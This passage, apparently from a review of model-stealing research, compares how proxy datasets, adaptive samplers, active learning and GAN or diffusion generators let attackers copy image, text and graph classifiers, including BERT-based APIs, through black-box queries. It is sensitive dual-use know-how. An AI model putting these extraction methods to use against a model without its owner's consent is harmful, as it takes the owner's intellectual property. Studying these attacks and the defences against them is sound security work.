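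Correia-Silva and colleagues drew partly on research into images that people can't recognise but that networks classify with 99% confidence. They argued that if a network responds strongly to such images, natural photographs from outside its domain might also be enough to reveal what it has learned. But confidence alone doesn't make a query useful. If the victim confidently gives every image the same label, the copy learns only to repeat that label.

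### Measuring coverage from the victim's answers

An attacker can check for this problem by counting how often each class comes out on top. Nayak and colleagues did so for their CIFAR-10 teacher with random noise, the computer-generated Clevr scenes and the SVHN house numbers. Here are their percentages converted to counts per 10,000 images, with the classes named in CIFAR-10's usual order:

| Top class | Random noise | Clevr | SVHN |
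|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0 | 2,241 | 344 |
| Car | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| Bird | 3 | 283 | 1,577 |
| Cat | 0 | 1,187 | 5,415 |
| Deer | 3 | 26 | 361 |
| Dog | 0 | 4,494 | 1,552 |
| Frog | 9,994 | 336 | 5 |
| Horse | 0 | 437 | 502 |
| Ship | 0 | 28 | 186 |
| Truck | 0 | 875 | 53 |

A simple measure of *coverage* is the number of classes with at least some minimum of images. With a minimum of 100, noise covers one class, and Clevr and SVHN cover seven each. To take account of how evenly the images are spread, one can calculate an effective number of classes from the shares f₁, …, f_K:

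effective number of classes = exp(−Σₖ fₖ log fₖ)

This equals K if every class gets the same share and 1 if one class gets everything. It is 1.0 for noise, 4.9 for Clevr and 4.1 for SVHN.

Coverage explains why the student trained on unbalanced noise did so badly on CIFAR-10, but not why SVHN worked slightly better without augmentation than Clevr, which has slightly better coverage. With augmentation, the two were practically equal, at 72.35% and 72.33%.

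Good coverage isn't enough. Balancing made coverage similar across the image sets, but photographs still worked better than computer-generated scenes, which worked better than noise. The remaining difference must come from the images themselves.

An attacker could measure coverage by sending a few hundred images from each candidate dataset before choosing one, but a trial this small would often miss rare classes. The classifier labels only 0.05% of SVHN images as frogs, so a trial with 500 SVHN images has a 78% chance of including none of these.

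Counting top classes also ignores everything else in a soft label. Suppose a victim with three classes returns (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for one image and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for another. The first class is on top both times, so the effective number of classes is 1. Applying the formula to the average vector, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), gives 2.5 instead. The second figure is more appropriate for an attacker who receives probabilities, provided the vectors differ from image to image. If the victim returned (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) for every image, the figure would still be 2.5, but the copy would learn nothing about what distinguishes the classes.

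### Resolution, texture and shape

Proxy images might also help because they resemble the victim's images in simpler ways, such as resolution, colour or texture. In *Knockoff Nets*, images of letters, clothing and Japanese characters all worked equally well for copying the digit classifier. Like the digits, these images are all small, grey and centred on one object, so low-level similarity could explain the result at least as well as variety could. However, digits are so easy to recognise that almost any reasonable proxy dataset might have worked.

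The eye-disease victim is a harder case because photographs of retinas look nothing like everyday photographs. The paper's adaptive sampler came to sample some ImageNet categories more often for this victim, including manhole covers, pizzas, shields and woks. These objects are round, like retinal photographs, so the victim may have responded to their shape, but the copy did no better with the sampler's queries than with random ones.

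Nayak and colleagues reduced their Clevr images to 32×32 pixels, the same size as SVHN and CIFAR images, so resolution can't explain why SVHN did so much better than Clevr on CIFAR-100 (40.59% against 17.45% with augmentation). Texture might explain it, since SVHN consists of real photographs, but the two sets also show different things. Separating these effects would require querying the classifier with several versions of the same photographs, such as blurred or without colour, which none of these studies did.

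### Random words and real sentences

Text makes it easier to compare two kinds of query while keeping the vocabulary similar. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers and question-answering systems based on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. They started each copy from the public BERT weights and used as queries either words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary or real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs.

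They tested four tasks:

- *sentiment*: decide whether a sentence is positive or negative
- *inference*: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- *answer extraction*: find the words in a paragraph that answer a question
- *yes/no questions*: answer a question about a paragraph with yes or no

The attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples, from 9,427 for yes/no questions to 392,702 for inference. For answer extraction, the table gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words in two answers overlap.

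| Task | Victim accuracy | Copy accuracy, random words | Copy accuracy, Wikipedia | Fidelity, random words | Fidelity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| Inference | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Answer extraction | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | – | 72.5% |

Copies trained on real text were always more accurate than copies trained on random text, but by less than 2 points on sentiment and inference. One of the random sentiment queries begins "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the victim assigned it a 76.54% probability of being negative. A copy trained on 67,349 queries like this one classified real sentences almost as well as the victim.

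The gap between random words and Wikipedia was much larger with fewer queries. With a tenth of the original number of queries, the sentiment copy reached 75.9% with random words and 89.6% with Wikipedia. With ten times the original number, it reached 90.1% and 91.4%. For answer extraction, the copy trained on random queries needed about ten times as many to score 85.8, close to the Wikipedia copy's 86.1. A poor proxy dataset therefore often raises the number of queries required more than it limits the final accuracy.

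For tasks that involve two pieces of text, the random queries were only partly random. In the inference task, the two sentences often share many words, so Krishna and colleagues made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. To make questions, they took words from the paragraph, put a question word such as "what" in front and added a question mark at the end. Without these adjustments, neither source of queries was sufficient. Apparently the queries needed a structure similar to the task's, even if they were meaningless.

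Krishna and colleagues also investigated why real text works better for answer extraction. They trained five victims on the same data with different random seeds and compared their answers. The answers agreed with an average F1 of 90.4 on the victims' own kind of test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Much of a victim's behaviour on nonsensical queries evidently depends on its particular training run, and copying that behaviour doesn't help a model answer real questions. Queries on which the five victims agreed also produced better copies, particularly when few queries were used.

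The copies had higher fidelity on the task's real questions than on new queries of the kind they had trained on. The Wikipedia copy scored 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on new Wikipedia queries, and the random-word copy scored 78.1 on real questions and 50.5 on new random-word queries. An attacker who estimated fidelity from held-out queries would greatly underestimate it here. Presumably, chance details of training make outputs on the held-out queries hard to predict, while both models rely on more regular patterns for real questions.

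All these copies started with extensive knowledge of language. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues used meaningless queries to copy a victim that worked in one language, starting the copy from a model pretrained on many languages. The copy learned the task and was much better at it than the victim in several other languages. The victim's answers can't have taught the copy those languages, so that ability must have come from pretraining.

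### Research papers, products and social networks

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) varies the proxy data on graphs, which are networks of connected items such as research papers linked by citations. The target is GraphCLIP, a large model pretrained on several kinds of graph, and the task is to assign each item to a category.

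GraphCLIP returns an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an item and its surroundings, instead of class probabilities. The user then finds the category whose description has the most similar embedding. The attacker trains the copy to produce the same embeddings. An embedding isn't tied to one set of classes, so it probably reveals more information than a probability vector, and the results apply only loosely to attacks on ordinary classifiers.

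In one experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the number of queries and the copy's architecture fixed and changed only the source of the queries. The sources were two collections of papers from the preprint server arXiv, a collection of medical papers from PubMed, and a mixture of all three. The table shows results for a copy with 2.9 million parameters, averaged over two test graphs of research papers (Cora and CiteSeer) and one of Wikipedia articles (WikiCS). The victim's average accuracy was 67.96%.

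| Query source | Accuracy, 1,000 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Accuracy, 100 queries | Fidelity, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-ArXiv | 67.26% | 82.89% | 62.84% | 73.16% |
| ArXiv-2023 | 65.39% | 76.61% | 49.72% | 58.30% |
| PubMed | 53.33% | 64.26% | 42.33% | 50.86% |
| Mixture | 65.72% | 78.28% | 57.72% | 64.32% |

PubMed did worst, although GraphCLIP had trained on it. With a model this broad, a dataset from the training data may not be close to the task used to test the copy. Xu and colleagues conclude that similarity between the queries and the test graphs matters more than whether the model trained on the queries.

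But PubMed is also less varied, with three categories compared with 40 in each arXiv collection. Another of their experiments suggests that variety matters more than subject. They trained copies on graphs from one domain at a time and tested them on Cora's research papers. The copy trained on academic graphs had 67.77% accuracy, and one trained on an online shop's products did nearly as well, at 66.67%. A copy trained on a Reddit graph with two categories reached only 57.32%. However, they didn't fix the number of queries, and the product graph has 2.4 million items, compared with 33,000 in the Reddit graph, so size may partly explain the gap.

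The two arXiv collections have the same number of categories and similar subjects, but ogbn-ArXiv gave better results on average. With 1,000 queries, its accuracy advantage came entirely from the Wikipedia graph, where its copy scored 66.33% and the ArXiv-2023 copy scored 58.79%. On the two graphs of research papers, the ArXiv-2023 copy was about one percentage point more accurate. The Wikipedia graph has around 18 links per item, ogbn-ArXiv has seven and ArXiv-2023 has fewer than two. The denser proxy graph may have prepared the copy better for a dense test graph.

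Larger copies lost less fidelity when the proxy data changed. When Xu and colleagues replaced the victim's pretraining graphs with three other public ones, average fidelity over seven test graphs fell from 85.8% to 82.8% for a copy with 11 million parameters, and from 80.2% to 67.8% for one with fewer than a million. The attacker had fewer items to query in the replacement graphs, so not all of the decline is due to their content.

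### Where proxy data work badly

The failures have no single obvious cause. Two of them, the eye-disease victim and Wang and Luan's tissue classifier, involve specialised medical images. These images differ from everyday photographs in subject, texture and shape all at once, so we can't tell from these results which difference makes copying harder.

Copying can work even when the differences between classes are fine. The victim bird classifier separates 200 species, and the copy reached 0.89 of its accuracy with soft labels. The bird copy in *Black-Box Dissector*, trained on hard labels, did much worse, though with half as many queries. A copy can apparently learn the differences between sparrows from everyday photographs if each of the victim's answers includes the probabilities of several species.

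The copy of the yes/no system learned nothing from random words. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no carries too little information for such a complex task, or that the original system was too inaccurate. Having only two possible answers can't be the whole reason, since the sentiment classifier also has two classes and its copy learned well from random words. Individual words such as "awful" can reveal a sentence's sentiment, and random text contains such words. But whether a paragraph supports an answer depends on how its words fit together, and random text provides almost no examples of this.

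Even the Wikipedia copy was weak on this task. Its accuracy was 66.8%, less than 5 points above the 62.1% from always giving the more common answer. With 50 times as many queries, its accuracy rose to 72.7% and its fidelity rose from 72.5% to 84.7%. The larger attack used 471,350 queries to copy a model trained on 9,427 examples.

### A change of proxy affects fidelity more

The image studies that compare proxy datasets (Orekondy and colleagues, Correia-Silva and colleagues, and Nayak and colleagues) all report how well the copy does the task, but none measured fidelity. Raj and Varma and the *Black-Box Dissector* paper did measure fidelity, but their results discussed above all come from ImageNet queries.

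In the text and graph studies, a worse proxy lowered fidelity (agreement with the original classifier) more than accuracy. Replacing Wikipedia text with random words lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and fidelity by 2.1 on sentiment, 1.5 and 1.8 on inference, and 7.0 and 8.5 on answer extraction. With 1,000 graph queries, switching from ogbn-ArXiv to PubMed lowered accuracy by 13.9 points and fidelity by 18.6. If the same is true for images, the small accuracy differences between ImageNet and OpenImages in *Knockoff Nets* may understate how much the choice matters to an attacker who copies a model for reconnaissance and needs high fidelity.

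The best proxy can depend on whether the attacker wants an accurate classifier or one that closely reproduces the original's predictions. On a graph of history books, where GraphCLIP had an accuracy of 53.32%, the copy trained on Reddit posts reached 58.95% accuracy and 73.35% fidelity. The copy trained on products was less accurate, at 50.14%, but had a higher fidelity of 85.67%.

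## Choosing or generating the queries from the proxy data

An attacker who has picked a proxy dataset still has to decide which of its images to send. Random sampling needs no preparation, but most of the queries go to whatever kinds of images are most common in the dataset. In *Knockoff Nets*, random sampling from a pool of 2.2 million images rarely selected any from the victim bird classifier's own dataset. The attacker can try to choose better images from the dataset or use it to train a generator that makes new ones.

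### Learning which labels pay

The adaptive sampler in *Knockoff Nets* uses the labels that come with public datasets to sort the images into groups. The labels don't have to match the victim's classes. Some groups may be more useful to query than others, so the attacker tries various groups and gradually concentrates on the more useful ones. Choosing between options with unknown rewards is known as a *bandit problem*.

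Orekondy and colleagues arrange the 1,000 ImageNet labels in a tree to avoid trying them one by one. They use a pretrained network's features to group similar labels into 30 clusters, which form the level between the root and the labels. OpenImages already has a hierarchy, and the tree for the pooled data has a node for each source dataset.

Every node z has a number H(z). Starting at the root, the attacker picks a branch at each level with probability

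π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ_z′ exp(H(z′))

where the sum runs over all the branches on offer. On reaching a label, they send the victim four images with that label and turn the answers into a reward r. The *gradient bandit* update then changes the number for the chosen branch z and for each branch z′ that they passed over:

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α(r − r̄)π(z′)

Here r̄ is the average recent reward, and α is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has chosen z. (These are the standard formulas. The preprint seems to leave out the exponential in the softmax's denominator and to print a plus sign in the last line.)

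Suppose the branches are birds, dogs and vehicles, each with H = 0 and therefore a probability of one third. The attacker picks birds for the first time and gets a reward of 0.8, above the recent average of 0.5. H rises to 0.20 for birds and falls to −0.10 for the other two, which changes the probabilities to about 0.40 for birds and 0.30 for each of the others. A reward below the average would have made birds less likely.

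The reward can have three parts, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- *certainty*: the victim's highest probability minus its second highest
- *diversity*: Σₖ max(0, p̄ₖ(t) − p̄ₖ(t − Δ)), where p̄ₖ(t) is the victim's average probability for class k at step t, and Δ is a fixed number of steps
- *copy error*: the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the answer of a working copy, which the attacker trains during the querying

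The certainty reward is the victim's highest class probability minus its second highest, and is meant to find images like those the victim trained on. The ImageNet image that the bird victim classified as a cactus wren scores 0.93, because its top two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.02. The gadwall image, with 0.14 and 0.13, scores 0.01. Rewarding only certainty might keep the attacker returning to one class, so the diversity reward favours classes whose average probability is rising. The copy-error reward favours images that the copy still gets wrong.

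### Large savings when the victim's data are in the pool

The table shows the accuracy of copies made with the adaptive sampler after 60,000 queries. The numbers in brackets are the differences from random sampling, in percentage points.

| Victim | Pool | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 82.7% (+6.1) | 76.2% (+0.8) | 74.2% (+0.6) |
| Birds | 74.7% (+6.4) | 69.7% (+1.7) | 70.1% (+4.5) |
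| Indoor scenes | 76.3% (+8.0) | 69.9% (+3.4) | 70.2% (+0.3) |
| Eye disease | 48.3% (−0.6) | 44.6% (−3.1) | 47.7% (+0.7) |

With the pool, the bird copy reached 68.3% after 10,000 queries, while random sampling took 60,000. But the pool contains the victim's training images, which this attacker isn't supposed to have. Its tree also has a separate node for the bird dataset, so the sampler can reach all of these images through one branch. In the first 2,000 steps, or 8,000 queries, the sampler drew images that overlapped with the victim's training data. Once these ran out, it moved on to labels such as "ostrich" and "jaguar". The sixfold reduction in queries therefore shows mainly that the sampler can find the victim's data when the pool contains it.

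The copy's accuracy fell by at most 3 points when the pool included only a tenth of the object victim's training images instead of all of them.

Without the victim's data, the savings were much smaller. The clearest was for birds with OpenImages, where the sampler reached 57% accuracy 1.5 times as fast as random choice. Orekondy and colleagues say the gain in accuracy was consistent across victims, but the eye-disease copy got worse with two of the three image sources. They also report the combination of rewards that worked best in each setting (certainty alone for the pool, all three rewards for ImageNet and OpenImages), but a real attacker has no test images for making that choice.

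In a comparison on the pool, a sampler without the tree needed twice as many queries to bring the bird copy to 50%.

### Why rewarding uncertainty did worse

Rewarding certainty is the opposite of the usual advice in *active learning*, the study of how to train a model with as few labelled examples as possible. Active learning methods typically request labels for the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain. If all the examples are birds, an uncertain one is probably close to the boundary between two species, and its label helps to place that boundary.

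The victim's output for a proxy image can be uncertain simply because the image has nothing to do with the task. Suppose the bird victim gives one photograph 0.48 for house finch and 0.47 for purple finch, and gives a truck 0.02 and 0.01 for its two leading species. The margin between the top two probabilities is 0.01 both times, but only the first output is very informative about how the victim separates finches. Orekondy and colleagues found that rewarding uncertainty on the pool did worse than rewarding certainty, which they also attribute to uncertainty favouring irrelevant images.

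Uncertain answers can still be useful, since a spread-out probability vector can reveal which features the victim uses. But the pool also contained the victim's own training images, which are better queries than the images that get uncertain answers. When the victim's data were absent, no reward improved much on random sampling, so the case against choosing uncertain images is weaker there.

The victim's uncertainty also has a practical drawback, because the attacker learns it only after paying for the query. The attacker can compute the copy's uncertainty for any number of images without querying the victim.

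### Choosing images with the copy's predictions

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the copy's predictions to choose individual images, so it doesn't need labels on the proxy dataset. The method is *pool-based* active learning, in which the learner can look through a whole collection before choosing. The preprint, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), contrasts this with accepting or rejecting examples one at a time from a stream, and with *query synthesis*, where the learner makes its own examples.

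With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker queries 6,000 random images and keeps 4,000 of the answers for validation.
2. They train a copy on the other 2,000.
3. They run the copy on all the images they haven't queried.
4. They use its predictions to choose another 1,400 images, query those, and train a new copy from scratch on everything collected so far.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until ten rounds have used up the budget.

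Pal and colleagues compare several rules for step 4. The *uncertainty* rule takes the images for which the copy's output has the highest entropy. *K-center* repeatedly adds the image whose predicted vector is farthest from those of all the images chosen so far. *DFAL* takes images for which a tiny change would alter the copy's top class, which means they lie close to its decision boundary. The last rule shortlists images with DFAL and then applies K-center to the shortlist, because images near the boundary can be very similar to each other.

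The victims returned hard labels. The proxy data were small ImageNet images for the image tasks and Wikipedia text for the text tasks. The table gives the copies' fidelity:

| Victim's task | Random, 10,000 queries | Uncertainty, 10,000 | K-center, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 queries | Uncertainty, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 91.64% | 94.64% | 95.80% | 97.36% | 97.38% | 97.95% |
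| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 63.36% | 64.20% | 76.82% | 76.75% | 78.26% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% | 67.30% | 70.89% | 83.84% | 85.49% | 85.93% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.45% | 77.19% | 77.12% | 82.36% | 83.49% | 83.96% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.67% | 73.48% | 77.67% | 79.23% | 82.17% | 82.90% |
| News topics | 74.51% | 75.47% | 75.87% | 84.20% | 87.04% | 85.96% |

K-center usually beat random choice, by half a point to 6 points in this table. Across all five budgets tested, it lost to random choice in one of the 15 image comparisons, while the uncertainty rule lost in six. The combined rule gave the best result in eight of the 15, but on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries it was 2 points worse than random choice.

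Differences of a point or two may be chance. On the IMDB reviews, the fidelity of the copy trained on randomly chosen queries fell from 78.79% with 15,000 queries to 74.70% with 20,000, though more data should not make a copy worse. An attacker also can't know in advance which selection rule will work best.

Receiving probabilities improved fidelity much more than choosing the images well did. With 10,000 queries and the best selection rule, probabilities raised fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs.

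The preprint's main claim is that its attack has 4.7 times the fidelity of an attack with random noise on image tasks. Most of that gain comes from using photographs. In the 2020 results for CIFAR-10, 100,000 noise queries gave a fidelity of 10.62%, and 30,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images gave seven times that.

Shafran and colleagues are sceptical of very query-efficient attacks for a related reason. They point out that the savings reported for active learning are smaller, and that these also come mostly from access to the original data. The adaptive sampler fits this pattern well.

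### Searching a generator's images

A selection rule can't find useful images that the proxy dataset doesn't contain. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the dataset to train a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers called a latent vector into an image, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. When the two are trained together on photographs of cats and dogs, the generator learns to produce images that look like cats and dogs. Small changes to the latent vector usually make small changes to the image.

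The attacker then searches for latent vectors whose images the victim confidently assigns to a chosen class:

1. They pick a class at random and draw 30 random latent vectors.
2. They generate the 30 images, query the victim, and score each image by the squared difference between the victim's vector and a vector with probability 1 on the chosen class.
3. They keep the ten best latent vectors and replace the other 20 with copies of those ten, altered by random noise.
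4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to ten rounds, or until the best score falls below 0.02. The search always stops once the chosen class gets more than 90%.
5. They train the copy on the best image, with the victim's probabilities as the label.

Like the certainty reward, the search favours images that the victim classifies with high confidence. It also covers the victim's classes evenly, because the attacker chooses the target class at random. One search started from a picture of a cat and ended with a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, which the victim classified as a squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. Another turned a dog's snout into a red patch, and the victim classified the result as a bald uakari, a red-faced monkey, with 99.98% confidence. Neither picture shows a monkey, but both contain colours and textures that the victim associates with monkeys.

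Bărbălău and colleagues tested how little proxy data the method needs. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy, and the proxy data came from 6 to 90 CIFAR-100 classes, none of which are in CIFAR-10. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

| Method | 90 classes | 40 classes | 10 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy images sent directly, as in *Knockoff Nets* | 74.5% | 65.7% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
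| *Black-Box Ripper* | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 69.9% |

With six classes, searching the generator's images nearly doubled the copy's accuracy. The two attacks differed in the number of images available as well as their variety. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the direct attack had at most 3,000 different images to send, while a generator can make as many as the attacker likes. The smaller proxy datasets also had classes less like those in CIFAR-10. The two smallest sets used a different type of GAN, which may be why ten classes worked better than 40.

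Other tests separate the effect of the search from that of the generator. One victim recognised ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy, and the proxy data were photographs of celebrities. Sending it the photographs directly produced a copy with 54.7% accuracy. Random images from a GAN raised this to 57.3%, and the search raised it to 69.4%. For a clothing classifier with CIFAR-10 as the proxy, the corresponding accuracies were 82.9%, 87.6% and 90.0%, so the generator contributed more than the search in that case.

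The method needs many queries, and Bărbălău and colleagues deliberately set no limit on them. If the attacker saves the scores of the ten survivors, one training image can require up to 230 queries, with 30 for the first group and 20 for each of ten further rounds.

### Training the generator and the copy together

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoid the search by changing the generator itself. Their method, DFMS, also begins with a GAN trained on proxy data, but then alternates between improving the generator and improving the copy. The generator has two goals. The discriminator pushes it to make images that resemble the proxy data, and a second loss pushes it to cover all the classes:

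L_div = Σₖ āₖ log āₖ

where āₖ is the average probability of class k over a batch of generated images. If one class has all the probability, the loss is 0, and if ten classes share it equally, the loss is −2.30. Minimising it is the same as maximising the effective number of classes, as calculated from the average vector in the previous section.

To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how a small change to an image would change the victim classifier's output. The victim's outputs don't include this information, so Sanyal and colleagues calculate it from the copy. They therefore query the victim only to label the generated images, not to update the generator.

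The attack was tested with hard labels on a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.52% accuracy, using a budget of 10 million queries for each proxy dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the proxy, the copy reached 72.83% accuracy. With synthetic images of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on a plain background, it reached only 43.56%.

On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the synthetic shapes did much better. The victim's accuracy was 95.59%, and the copy trained with shapes reached 84.51%, close to the copies trained with SVHN's house numbers (84.83%) and with ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes (85.53%). Using forty CIFAR-100 classes gave 92.06%. Simple shapes are apparently enough to separate ten classes but not 100, which agrees with what Nayak and colleagues found for noise and computer-generated scenes.

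Varying the size of the shapes also helped. In a test on another CIFAR-10 victim, large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone gave 56.30%, and a mixture gave 85.92%.

*Knockoff Nets* left open whether an attacker should train on recovered logits instead of probabilities. In a version of DFMS for soft labels, Sanyal and colleagues recover the victim's centred logits and train the copy to minimise the absolute differences between these and its own. With synthetic images, this gave 91.24% accuracy, compared with 88.40% for the KL divergence. Recovered logits can therefore help, at least with generated queries and precise probabilities.

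### When the generator can draw the task's classes

The GANs in these attacks were trained on images chosen to differ from the victim's. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text and was trained on a very wide range of images.

For each victim, the attacker generates 200,000 images with prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by the name of one of the victim's classes. The attacker first trains the copy to predict the class named in the prompt, which takes no queries. The attacker then sends the victim a small sample of the images, spread evenly over the classes, and continues training the copy on the victim's outputs.

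Shi and colleagues' copy reached 88.8% accuracy after 5,000 soft-label queries to a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.9% accuracy. Data-free attacks with the same number of queries scored between 10.7% and 13.4% (guessing gives 10%), but they normally use millions of queries, so the comparison is weak. Shi and colleagues don't compare their copies' accuracy with that of copies made from ordinary proxy images. Raj and Varma's large pretrained copy reached about 94% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 ImageNet queries and only hard labels. The victims and copies differ, so this doesn't show which attack is better, but it does show that an attack can work with so few queries without a diffusion model.

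The generated images also teach the copy a great deal before the victim is involved:

| Victim | Victim accuracy | Copy, no queries | Copy, hard labels | Copy, soft labels | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 72.3% | 150,000 |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 hard labels added about one point to the accuracy the copy had already reached by training on the prompts. (One passage of the paper gives 87% for this budget, but the tables don't support it.) Soft labels added 8 points. On CIFAR-100, querying the victim added much more, though with 30 times as many queries. When Shi and colleagues skipped the training on prompts, the CIFAR-10 copy reached only 47.9% with hard labels.

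The generated images are closer to a synthetic version of the task data than to the unrelated images in *Knockoff Nets*, because class overlap is 100% by design and each image comes with a label that is usually right. They are still technically out-of-distribution, but so are bird photographs from a different source, which can unsurprisingly teach a model about birds.

A useful test is how accurate the copy is before its first query. A network trained on ImageNet's own labels has no output for most bird species, so the bird copy must learn nearly everything about telling them apart from the victim's outputs. The diffusion attack's CIFAR-10 copy starts at 80.6% accuracy, so its final accuracy is weak evidence of whether unrelated inputs can teach a task. By the same test, *Black-Box Ripper* and DFMS still count as attacks with out-of-distribution data, since their generators are trained on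 proxy images without the names of the victim's classes.

The diffusion attack also needs those names, and its generator must be able to draw what they refer to. Shi and colleagues tested it on everyday objects, animals and fruit, which appear in many public photographs. The five stages of diabetic eye disease would be a harder test, because the generated images would have to show the small retinal lesions that distinguish one stage from the next.

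## What the attack saves compared with collecting real task data

In the diffusion attack, the copy is already fairly accurate before the attacker queries the victim, so not all of its final accuracy comes from the victim's outputs. The same problem arises whenever the attacker has some data from the task. To measure what the attack saved, we need to know how accurate the model would have been without the victim, and how much it would have cost to collect enough real data to reach the same accuracy.

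Researchers who study model stealing usually assume that the attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labelling data. In a 2023 paper, published in revised form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, Shafran and colleagues argue that the attacker often saves only on labelling, because current attacks implicitly rely on inputs from the victim's own distribution. An attacker who already has such inputs uses the victim as a "labelling oracle", a cheap replacement for human labellers. They conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than the other factors they studied, including how the attacker chooses the queries.

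### Mixing real images with other queries

One of the two victims classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other classifies sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset Krishna and colleagues used for their inference task. As in their comparison of soft and hard labels, the attacker has a share of the victim's training inputs and fills the rest of a fixed query budget with other inputs. The CIFAR-10 budget is 50,000 queries, so an attacker with a 10% share has 5,000 real images and sends 45,000 other queries. These can be random or come from a different dataset or a generator.

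On CIFAR-10, where the victim's accuracy was 95.5%, a copy trained only on 10% of the real images reached 79.2%, and one trained only on 50% reached 92.1%. Adding other queries helped greatly when the attacker had 1% of the real images, but added at most 1.4 points when the attacker had 50%.

The copy with half of the real images was only 3.4 points behind the victim, so the 1.4-point gain from the extra queries closed up to 41% of that gap. There were also fewer extra queries in this case, because the total query budget was fixed. An attacker with 1% of the real images sends 49,500 other queries, while one with 50% sends 25,000.

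Real images were still much more useful than images of random pixels. Going from 5,000 to 25,000 real images raised accuracy by 12.9 points, while adding 45,000 random-pixel images to 5,000 real ones raised it by only 2 or 3 points.

### With no real images

The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* has no task data. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested this case in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, on the CIFAR-10 victim that Shafran and colleagues later used. The table compares their copies with the two that Shafran and colleagues trained only on real images.

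| What the attacker queries with | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 93.5% |
| 25,000 real CIFAR-10 images | 92.1% |
| 20 million generated images | 88.1% |
| 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images | 79.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% |

The two papers may have trained their copies differently, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between the public datasets is large. Images from CIFAR-100 worked at least as well as 25,000 real training images, while SVHN's images of house numbers worked less well than 5,000. The 66.6% was the best result from any training setting Truong and colleagues tried with SVHN.

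They explain the success of CIFAR-100 largely by its origin, since both CIFAR datasets come from the larger TinyImages collection. The classes are different but the pictures are of the same kind, so CIFAR-100 is only slightly out-of-distribution for this victim.

To vary the distance more gradually, Truong and colleagues blended each proxy image with a CIFAR-10 image:

query = (1 − λ) · CIFAR-10 image + λ · proxy image

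The attacker sends real CIFAR-10 images at λ = 0 and only proxy images at λ = 1. The copy's accuracy fell as the blend moved away from CIFAR-10, whether the proxy was SVHN or MNIST.

Poor queries can be enough when the task is easy. Completely random inputs produced a copy of an SVHN house-number classifier with over 84% accuracy. In *MAZE* (2020), another paper on data-free attacks, querying a clothing classifier with handwritten digits produced a copy with a relative accuracy of only 0.41. In *Knockoff Nets*, querying a digit classifier with pictures of clothing had given 0.98, so a pair of datasets can work in one direction and fail in the other.

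Truong and colleagues suspected that, for a complex task, obtaining a good proxy dataset might cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. That clearly isn't true for their own CIFAR-10 victim, because anyone can download CIFAR-100. It is more plausible for victims trained on rare or private data, which, they point out, tend to be the most valuable.

### A victim that returns false answers

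Shafran and colleagues also altered their victim classifier to return a plausible but false answer whenever its confidence in a prediction was low. A bird classifier altered this way might respond to a truck with convincing probabilities for a gull, and the attacker could not easily tell that they were made up. Queries unrelated to the task then lost the value they had against the original victim.

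This is good evidence that an owner can make proxy data weak, but it doesn't show that they are weak when the owner does nothing. If the copies had learned nothing from unrelated inputs, replacing the answers with false ones would have made no difference. Like the drawing of a boundary that bends outside the task, the altered victim is an example of what a classifier could do with unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary classifier hasn't been altered this way, and the CIFAR-100 result shows how much a copy can learn from its answers.

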